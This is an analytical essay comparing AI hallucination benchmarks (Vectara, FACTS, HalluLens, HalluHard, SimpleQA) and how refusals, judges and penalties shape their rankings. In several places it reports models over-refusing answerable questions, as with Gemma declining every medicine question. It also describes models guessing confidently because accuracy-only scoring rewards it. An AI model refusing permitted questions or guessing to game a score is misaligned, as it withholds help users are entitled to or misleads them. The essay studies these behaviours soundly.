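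Refusals can substantially affect a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model summarises 95% of the articles and HHEM flags 3.3% of those summaries. If the model would have hallucinated on every article it refused, its rate over all the articles would be 8.1%. Vectara's chart of the leading models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

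Vectara's method sets a maximum length for summaries but no minimum, so a single vague sentence counts as much as a full paragraph and has fewer chances to contain an error. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, so readers can check for this effect. The *Hallucination Leaderboard* for 12 August 2025 suggests that brevity does not explain the large differences between models. Google's old Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words per summary and had a hallucination rate of 18.3%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting averaged 96 words and had a rate of 1.4%.

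Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and one of its own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. This doesn't show that the results are biased, but a company that owns the judge is well placed to build a model that the judge will score well. The articles in the current test are also private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them and for outsiders to check the verdicts.

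The accuracy of HHEM's verdicts matters most when rates are low. If HHEM wrongly flagged 2% of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinated would still have a rate of 2%. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announced the version used for the August 2025 rankings, reports that this version detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but both are old models. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time on a set of deliberately difficult summaries, though they presumably do better on ordinary ones.

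### A harder set of documents

The original test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Vectara calculated the rates on only the 831 documents that every model summarised. By August 2025, 25 models had rates below 2%, or fewer than 17 hallucinated summaries each, so changing a few verdicts could move a model several places on the leaderboard.

Vectara replaced these documents in November 2025 with 7,731 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Some run to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About half are complex, such as an extract from a technical manual on how a processor starts up. The table compares rates on the two sets.

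| Model | Original documents, August 2025 | New documents, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate in the November standings, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, did not make the top 25. All these companies have changed their line-ups since, so the standings are a poor guide to which model to use now.

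The models' ranking changed as well as their hallucination rates. On the original documents, Flash-Lite produced about 24 hallucinated summaries and gpt-oss-120b about 20, a gap that could easily be chance. On the new documents, gpt-oss-120b's rate was at least three times Flash-Lite's.

The exact cause of the increase is hard to identify. Vectara found that rates rose with the length and complexity of the article, so the documents probably account for much of it. But Vectara also rewrote the prompt, and it now calculates each model's rate on whichever articles that model summarised, instead of on a common set. The reasoning setting alone can also change a model's rate, as it did by 3.5 points for GPT-5 on the original documents.

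### Faithful but false, unfaithful but true

Suppose an article says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, when it actually opened in 1889. A summary that repeats the 1899 date is faithful to the article but false. Changing the date to 1889 would make the summary true but unfaithful, because the model would be replacing the article's date with one from its training data.

Vectara's prompt and the FACTS instructions both forbid the correction. This is reasonable if the reader wants to know what a contract or a witness statement says, but less helpful if they want to know when the tower opened. The same problem arises with articles that have gone out of date. A faithful summary of an old article about PayPal would name Alex Chriss as chief executive, so it would pass a test of faithfulness but fail FreshQA.

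A model that knows more has more outside facts to add, which could make it fail in a way that less informed models do not. Vectara's rates do not separate true additions from false ones, so they cannot show how often models fail by adding true facts.

### How FACTS judges grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests other tasks as well as summarisation. Hired writers produced its 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. In one, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for human window cleaners.

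In FACTS, language models judge whether each response addresses the request and whether the supplied document supports it. The first check keeps a model from avoiding errors by saying almost nothing. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue, the document supports the reply, but it counts as inaccurate because it doesn't usefully answer the question. Disqualifying evasive responses lowered FACTS scores by 1 to 5 points and reversed the order of the top two models. Vectara treats refusals more leniently, leaving them out of the rate.

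The judges also check whether the document supports every claim, and they mark the whole response inaccurate if even one claim is unsupported. In an example from one of the judging prompts, the text says only that apples are red and bananas are yellow, so the sentence "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported even if it is true. The final score is the average of the judges' scores.

The first version used three judges, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with two newer ones. Both teams compared the judges with human annotators, on samples of about 400 and 320 responses. They report macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies grounded responses and how well it identifies ungrounded ones. A perfect judge would score 100, and one that passed every response would score about 45. The error percentages for the two newer judges are calculated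 from the published figures.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 71 | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 70 | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 70 | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 65 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 65 | 32% | 27% |

The newer judges are no worse than the original three. The second sample was harder, and the original judges scored only 53 to 60 on it with their original type of prompt. But the newer judges' error rates are still high for a test that reports scores to a tenth of a point. If the two newer judges made errors at these rates for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, and one whose responses were all ungrounded would score about 42%. The rates clearly vary between models, because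 OpenAI's o3 scored 36%, which is below 42%. Still, a score in the seventies may be much closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, which depend on the judge. GPT-4o passed 50% of the public-set responses from OpenAI's o1-preview, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69% of them. But Jacovi and colleagues got the same order of models whether they combined the three judges' rankings or averaged their scores. They also found that judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average. The current judges come from Google and OpenAI, which could give those companies' models a slight advantage over Anthropic's and xAI's.

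### Separating grounding, recall and search

Google DeepMind (2025) and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, launched the larger FACTS suite in December 2025. It adds three tests to the one on grounding:

- **Parametric:** 2,104 short questions that the model answers from memory. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer, and human annotators confirmed that Wikipedia supports each answer.
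- **Search:** 1,884 questions, many of which need several steps. Every model uses the same search engine.
- **Multimodal:** about 1,500 questions about images. A response has to include the essential facts and contradict none.

The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four parts. The table shows six of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, with their rank on each part in brackets. It leaves out the image questions, although they count towards the overall score.

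| Model | Overall | Grounding | Parametric (recall) | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 (4th) | 76.4 (1st) | 83.8 (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 (1st) | 63.2 (2nd) | 63.9 (13th) |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 (14th) | 57.1 (4th) | 74.8 (4th) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 (5th) | 30.6 (10th) | 73.2 (6th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 (2nd) | 30.7 (9th) | 60.0 (15th) |
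| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 (7th) | 16.0 (14th) | 67.9 (7th) |

The overall scores of o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus are less than a point apart, but o3 is 26 points ahead on recall and 26 points behind on grounding. Someone who wants summaries of medical reports should choose a different model from someone who wants answers to trivia questions, but they can't tell that from the overall score because it averages these differences out. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the component scores separately.

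On Vectara's original documents, o3 also did poorly, with a hallucination rate of 6.8%, compared with 1.9% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its low grounding score on FACTS is therefore probably not due only to the FACTS judges.

Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding and last on search. This seems to contradict Vectara's claim that its leaderboard is a good indicator of how accurately models answer from search results, but the choice of search questions may have put the Gemini 2.5 models at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and two of the four groups of questions excluded any that a Gemini model could answer with search. Success also depends on finding the right pages, which a summarisation test does not involve.

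Different models still led different parts of FACTS in the latest standings, from March 2026, as reported by the newsletter writer Doroshenko. GPT-5.2 was first on grounding with 76.17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on recall with 78.93% and search with 85.56%.

### From summaries to closed-book questions

Vectara has described its hallucination rate for summarisation as a "good analogue" for how truthful models are overall. Part of its argument is that summaries are easier to check, because they can be compared with the source. Checking without a source is harder because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what a model learned in training, and a judge that could check any statement would itself have to be largely free of hallucination.

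This is a good reason to test summarisation, but it does not show that the results apply to closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory. The parametric part of FACTS addresses the same difficulty differently. Its questions have human-checked answers, and the facts appear in Wikipedia, which most developers are thought to use in training.

The FACTS results give the analogy little support. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between grounding and closed-book accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is only 0.28. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Comparing two models from the same family is more informative, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4 points on grounding but by more than 32 points on closed-book accuracy.

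Similarly, on Vectara's original list, GLM-4-9B-Chat had a hallucination rate of 1.3% and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 1.4%. GLM-4-9B-Chat has 9 billion parameters and can run on a single good graphics card. Summarising a short news article requires little knowledge beyond the article itself, so a small model can do it about as faithfully as a large one.

Closed-book error rate matters as well as accuracy, because models differ in how often they abstain. GPT-5 mini ranked 14th on recall largely because it declined 68% of the questions. It got about 16% wrong, the lowest error rate of all 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 5% and got about 64% wrong. If models are ranked by closed-book error rate instead of accuracy, the correlation with grounding rises to about 0.42. That is compatible with some shared tendency to avoid unsupported claims, but also with no relationship.

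A low hallucination rate on summarisation is therefore decent evidence that a model will keep to a supplied text, at least when the texts and instructions resemble those in the test. It is very little evidence of what the model knows, and weak evidence of whether it will admit ignorance. Nearly every article contains enough material for a summary, so the model seldom has a good reason to decline, whereas it would have one if asked a closed-book question about an obscure or nonexistent person.

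## Invented entities, false citations and refusals reported separately

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models answer questions about real things and decline questions about invented ones, and it counts refusals separately from wrong answers. *HalluHard* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) asks models to cite a source for every factual claim, and it counts citations of sources that do not exist separately from citations of real sources that do not support the claim. Because each benchmark breaks the hallucination rate into parts, readers can check whether a model that does well on one part also does well on the others.

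### Training data as the standard

Bang and colleagues think hallucination and factuality need separate tests because they are judged against different things. Factuality is judged against the world, while a hallucination is a statement inconsistent with what the model had access to, either its training data (extrinsic) or the text in the prompt (intrinsic). They recommend Vectara's leaderboard for measuring intrinsic hallucination, so their own new tests cover only the extrinsic type.

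Under this definition, a model that repeats a misconception from its training data or gives an outdated answer is wrong but not hallucinating. Bang and colleagues therefore classify TruthfulQA and FreshQA as tests of factuality. They argue that hallucination and factual error have different remedies, since refusing when unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge. They also note that the truth can be disputed and can change, while a given model's training data is fixed.

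The definition is lenient, because a statement supported anywhere in the training data does not count as a hallucination, and a very large collection of text supports many false statements. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, much as FACTS does for its recall questions.

With Wikipedia as the standard, nearly every answer counted as a hallucination is also factually wrong. Bang and colleagues found that their short questions ranked models much as SimpleQA, a factuality test from OpenAI, did. So in practice, their definition affects which questions they ask more than how they grade the answers. But it does change how they interpret a refusal, because a model that declines a question covered by its training data has failed to use something it could have learned.

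### Three tasks and their formulas

The new tests have three parts:

- **PreciseWikiQA:** 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The pages range from obscure to well known.
- **LongWiki:** 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. Language models split each answer into claims and check them against Wikipedia.
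- **NonExistentRefusal:** prompts about things that do not exist. In 8,000 of them, the name recombines parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria or medicines, as in the animal "Penapis lusitanica". Another 1,950 concern businesses, events and products that language models made up.

Each evaluation uses new questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Repeated runs still gave similar results, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point or less on the short questions.

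Bang and colleagues calculate two rates for the short questions:

false refusal rate: r = refusals ÷ all questions

hallucination rate when not refusing: h = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − refusals)

The second formula is the error rate among attempts, with unverifiable answers counted as wrong. The two rates determine both accuracy, (1 − r)(1 − h), and the error rate over all questions, (1 − r)h. GPT-4o, for example, refused 4.1% of the questions and got 45.2% of the rest wrong, so its accuracy was 0.959 × 0.548, or about 52.6%.

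A question about an invented thing has no correct answer, so one figure, the false acceptance rate, is enough. It is the share of prompts to which the model responds as if the thing were real.

### Models that change places

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are more useful for comparing the measures than for choosing a model. The table shows six of the models. All figures are percentages, and those for long answers are 100 minus the published percentage of supported claims.

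| Model | False refusals | Wrong when not refusing | Accuracy | Unsupported claims in long answers | Invented things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 29.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 43.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 54.6 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6 | 51.3 | 17.7 | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9 | 78.1 | 18.4 | 47.2 | 29.6 |
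| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 75.5 | 24.2 | 61.9 | 83.5 |

Of the 13 models, GPT-4o had the smallest share of unsupported claims in long answers but ranked tenth on invented entities. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, ranked second on invented entities and tenth on long answers. It also had the lowest error rate over all the short questions, 8.2%, but the lowest accuracy, 8.7%, so its error rate alone would make it look like the most reliable model.

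Despite these reversals, the results suggest some overlap between the tasks. Llama 3.1 405B ranked first on two of the three tasks and fourth on long answers, while the two Mistral models did badly on all three. The rank correlation between long answers and invented things, calculated from the published figures, is 0.48, and each has a correlation of 0.62 with the error rate among attempts on short questions. These estimates are rough because they cover only 13 models from six developers. The long-answer figures are the least certain, because the automatic grader agreed with human annotators on only 76.8% of claims, compared with about 95% or more of its judgements on the other tasks.

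### When is a refusal false?

Calling a refusal false implies that the model could have answered, which may not be true of a small model that retains little of its training data. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, seldom refused. They got 13% and 17% of the short questions right and more than 70% wrong. If Llama 3.1 8B retained about as much as they did, most of its refusals were sensible even though the benchmark counts them as false, because answering would have added only a few correct answers and many more wrong ones.

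A low false acceptance rate can also be misleading. Google's Gemma models scored a perfect 0% on invented medicines because they refused to give information about any medicine. This is why results on real and invented things need to be reported together. (Whether refusing too often and refusing too seldom reflect separate traits is a further question.)

Even among invented things, acceptance varied with the type of name. GPT-4o accepted 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products but 66% of the recombined names. Among the recombined names, it accepted 22% of the medicines and 91% of the bacteria. A plausible explanation is that recombined Latin names contain real words, which the model can use to construct an answer.

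Fan and colleagues found a related pattern in a smaller experiment with short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and had more trouble with the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure titles appear in the training data just enough to encourage a guess, while invented ones leave no consistent trace. A test made up entirely of invented things could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with obscure facts.

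### Two ways for a citation to fail

*HalluHard* contains 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. After the model answers, another language model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. For all the subjects except coding, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions and sampled up to five cited claims from each response. A judge, also built on a language model, searches the web and reads full documents where it can. It makes two checks:

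1. **Reference:** does the cited source exist, and do the details of the citation match it?
2. **Content:** does the source fully support the claim?

A citation to a nonexistent paper fails the reference check. In one example of a content failure, a model cited a real American court case about Zatarain's, which sold a product called "Fish-Fri", for a general rule about when puns and double meanings count as descriptive in trademark law. The court had treated "Fish-Fri" as descriptive but had not stated that rule. Someone who checked only that the case existed might have trusted the claim.

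The judge missed this error, but a human annotator caught it. In a sample of 100 legal claims, the annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of the reference checks and 86% of the content checks. The judge can also be too strict. It once failed a reference because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645, so not every reference failure is an invented source.

Both problems occur outside benchmarks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. In Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, about one claim in nine lacked support from its cited source, according to an analysis reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026).

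The HalluHard rate is an error rate among cited claims, so it does not show how often a model declines to answer. The software that extracts claims skips expressions of uncertainty, and any it does extract do not count as hallucinations. A model could therefore improve its rate by making fewer risky claims. HalluLens reports refusals but does not ask for citations, so neither benchmark reports invented entities, false citations and refusals all at once.

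### What search repaired

Fan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, both from late 2025, with and without web search. On research questions, search reduced Opus's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%. With search, the two models had almost the same reference failure rate, but GPT-5.2 Thinking had a much higher content failure rate.

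The two categories in these figures overlap. For legal claims, the judge must fail a claim on the content check if it fails the reference check, and Fan and colleagues describe the instructions for research claims as similar. Subtracting reference failures from content failures leaves the claims that cite a real source but aren't adequately supported by it. The last two columns below use this subtraction.

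| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Real source, claim unsupported (share of all claims) | Claim unsupported (share of claims with a real source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 48% |

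Search made GPT-5.2 Thinking less likely to misreport the real sources it cited, though it helped Opus much more. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that the source didn't support fell from 64% to 48%. As a share of all claims, these errors hardly changed, from 45.7% to 45.2%, because many more of the model's citations were to real sources when it used search.

Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they retrieved. A search result can be enough to confirm that a paper exists, but checking what the paper found usually requires the text. Opus also cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT-5.2 Thinking more often retrieved research papers, so Opus may have done better partly because it chose sources it could read.

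The benefit of search also depended on the subject. These are the overall hallucination rates:

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

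Search helped Opus more than GPT-5.2 Thinking on research and medicine, but on coding it halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate and did not improve Opus's. The coding rates are not directly comparable with the others because they are the share of whole responses that contain an invented package, a wrong installation step or a misused function. Still, the reversal makes it hard to call either model better at using search overall.

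### Errors in later turns

On legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think this happens because the model builds on its earlier answers, including their mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

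Repetition probably explains only part of the increase. Most of the wrong references were not repeated, although an early mistake could also lead to new ones. The questions also change from turn to turn. On coding, the rate fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions that narrowed the task, for example from building a program to fixing one function. Follow-up questions about law or medicine could have the opposite effect if they ask for more obscure details. Asking the same follow-up question after a corrected version of the first answer would help separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the effect of changing questions.

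A measured hallucination rate also depends on the length of the conversation. Most of these models would have a lower rate on legal questions if HalluHard stopped after one answer, with the same opening questions and judge.

### Does an uneven response show separate failures?

One could argue from the search results that citing nonexistent sources and misreporting real ones are separate failures, because if they had the same cause, a remedy that nearly eliminated one should have done much the same to the other.

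However, parts of one property can respond at different speeds. An antibiotic may bring down a patient's fever in two days while the cough from the same infection lasts two weeks. The reflective model allows for this because each error rate responds to the shared property with its own strength λ. An uneven response in one language model is therefore weak evidence against a common cause.

Comparing two models is a better test. If the λs are the same for both, the ratio between the reductions in the two kinds of error should be roughly the same too. Search cut Opus's reference failures by 82% and its share of unsupported claims among real sources by 67%, but the reductions for GPT-5.2 Thinking were 77% and 24%. A single property with fixed λs cannot easily explain why the models improved by similar amounts on the first measure and very different amounts on the second.

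However, search mainly gives the model more information, whereas this test assumes that it works by reducing a tendency to hallucinate. Even if both models have the same constant tendency to say more than their evidence supports, a model that can read its sources will make fewer unsupported claims than one that sees only titles and short extracts. Differences in the search tools and in the choice of sources could therefore produce the uneven results on their own.

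A fairer experiment would give both models the same full papers and the same questions. If the gap in unsupported claims disappeared, access to the text would be the likely explanation. If it remained, that would be better evidence that using a source accurately is a separate ability. Some gap might remain, because in a small experiment by Walters and colleagues, putting the right page in the prompt eliminated one model's outdated answers but only halved another's.

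Whether or not a hallucination rate measures one property, there is a case for reporting the errors separately, because users need to check for them in different ways. When GPT-5.2 Thinking answers research questions without search, checking whether each cited source exists would catch about 38% of its content failures. When it answers with search, the same check would catch only about 12%, and users would have to read the sources to find the rest.

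## SimpleQA: how penalties for errors reorder two models

HalluLens and HalluHard separate different kinds of failure. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024, has only one kind of question, but the ranking of two models can still depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. In OpenAI's figures, the small reasoning model o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

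### Questions that models got wrong

SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and a second person answered it independently. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). Each question also needed a single answer that would not change over time, so the answer key should not go out of date as FreshQA's does.

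A language model then grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted (abstained). A response that contains a mistake counts as incorrect even if the mistake is hedged. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

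The question writers also saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the four responses was incorrect, they had to write a different question. This keeps the test difficult, but means the error rate can't be used to estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

Suppose the writers draft 1,000 questions. Models always answer 900 of them correctly, and on the other 100 any response has a 60% chance of being wrong. The error rate on all 1,000 questions is 6%. The rule removes the 900 easy questions and keeps about 97 of the hard ones, so the error rate on the finished test is 60%, although the models are the same. The rule also removes questions that all four models declined, so it favours questions that models answer falsely over questions they answer with "I don't know".

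Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions seem to be hard for models generally.

SimpleQA can also be a poor guide to how much a new model has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SimpleQA error rates, without web access, of 46% for o3 and 40% for its successor, GPT-5-thinking, a relative fall of 13%. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing, the share of factual claims containing an error fell by 65%. Much of this difference could come from browsing and from counting claims instead of questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much is due to SimpleQA's selection of hard questions. The grader for the second test agreed with human reviewers on only 75% of claims. Still, a reader who used the SimpleQA figures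 to judge everyday reliability would misjudge both how often the models make errors and how much they have improved.

The error rates differ even more on LongFact and FActScore, two tests that ask for long answers. OpenAI reports that five of its models, including GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, got 0.6% to 5.7% of their claims wrong when they could browse.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

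Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that the original test was repetitive and contained errors. For example, it had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and almost a third of its answers were dates. The researchers kept at most one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and dropped questions sourced from websites that restrict AI training on their content. They then balanced the topics and answer types, and corrected or removed questions with conflicting sources, which left 1,073 questions.

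They also changed the grading. Many numerical answers now have an acceptable range, so a model that gives the 1989 length of a Cape Town cycle race as 103 kilometres is now marked correct, although the key has 105. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as an abstention. Without that rule, a model might score higher by listing all its guesses.

Correcting the answer key made the test easier, so Haas and colleagues removed another 73 questions that leading models could all answer. Removing them lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4% to 55.6%, though the model had not changed. SimpleQA Verified is therefore a cleaner test than the original but no better as an estimate of errors in ordinary use.

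The selection of questions may also have affected some models more than others. At several stages, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new version than on the old one, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Favouring questions that a model, or a closely related one, had got wrong would produce this pattern. But the newer Gemini models' scores did not fall much, so selection is probably not the whole explanation.

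Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists scores of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (transcribed in November 2025 in Kellogg, *Gemini 3 model card leaked*). Google DeepMind published the same figures for the two Gemini models in December 2025. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools score almost 100%, so these differences concern only what models recall from memory and whether they answer.

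Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. When the research group Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions with no further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified*). A large part of Gemini's lead over Claude could therefore come from answering more often.

On 27 August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The models it retested had declined to answer an average of 15% of questions, and that share fell to under 1%. Epoch AI reports only accuracy, which is now a better measure of knowledge, but the results no longer measure restraint. It also withdrew its earlier scores, since the same 1,000 questions had measured something different before the change.

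### Two models and six figures

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares GPT-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini on SimpleQA to argue that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Measure | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
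| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Error rate among attempts | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% |
| Error share of non-correct responses | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |
| F-score | 30% | 24% |

Wei and colleagues proposed the F-score to summarize SimpleQA results. o4-mini ranks first only on accuracy. GPT-5-thinking-mini does better on all three error rates, but by different margins. Its error rate among attempts is about seven tenths of o4-mini's, while the share of its non-correct responses that are errors is about a third of o4-mini's.

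The GPT-5 system card gives the same accuracy and error rates. But OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), published a few months earlier, gives o4-mini an accuracy of 20% and an error rate of 79%. OpenAI warns that figures for older models can change because it tests the latest version of each. By the earlier figures, GPT-5-thinking-mini would lead on accuracy too.

### The penalty that reverses the order

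With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 − 0.26L per question and o4-mini scores 0.24 − 0.75L. The penalty L* at which they tie satisfies

0.22 − 0.26L* = 0.24 − 0.75L*,

which gives

L* = (0.24 − 0.22)/(0.75 − 0.26) = 0.02/0.49 ≈ 0.04.

GPT-5-thinking-mini leads once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1/25 of the credit for a correct one. Over 100 questions, o4-mini gives 2 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones, so preferring it means accepting about 25 extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. That could be reasonable if checking an answer takes almost no effort, as when a user wants suggestions to try in a search box, but it's hard to defend for someone who plans to rely on the answers.

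A penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, so o4-mini leads only under scoring rules that favor answering over abstaining even when a model's confidence in its answer is just 5%.

The value of L* is uncertain. OpenAI rounds its figures to whole percentages, and rounding alone means L* could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06. Haas and colleagues tested the same two models on SimpleQA Verified and found that GPT-5-thinking-mini (listed as GPT-5 mini) got 17.3% right and 23.1% wrong, while o4-mini got 23.0% right and 73.5% wrong. Those results give an L* of 0.11. With o4-mini's earlier SimpleQA results, GPT-5-thinking-mini leads at every penalty, so the two models' scores never cross. In all three comparisons, GPT-5-thinking-mini is ahead when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a ninth of a point.

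GPT-5-thinking-mini's lead does not show that answering as it does is better than abstaining. The table gives both models' scores per 100 questions, calculated from OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, and the scores of a model that always abstains.

| Penalty (L) | Confidence threshold | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 15.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
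| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 | 0 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.32, o4-mini scores worse than if it had answered no questions. The same is true of GPT-5-thinking-mini from 0.85. If a wrong answer harms a user as much as a correct one helps, the user would be better off using neither model for these questions, unless search was available.

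### What the F-score rewards

Wei and colleagues wanted one number that would take account of both accuracy and reliability. They used the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. If c, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, this simplifies to

F = 2c/(2c + 2i + a).

For GPT-5-thinking-mini, F is 44/(44 + 52 + 52), or 29.7%. For o4-mini, it is 48/(48 + 150 + 1), or 24.1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini has the higher score because a wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention.

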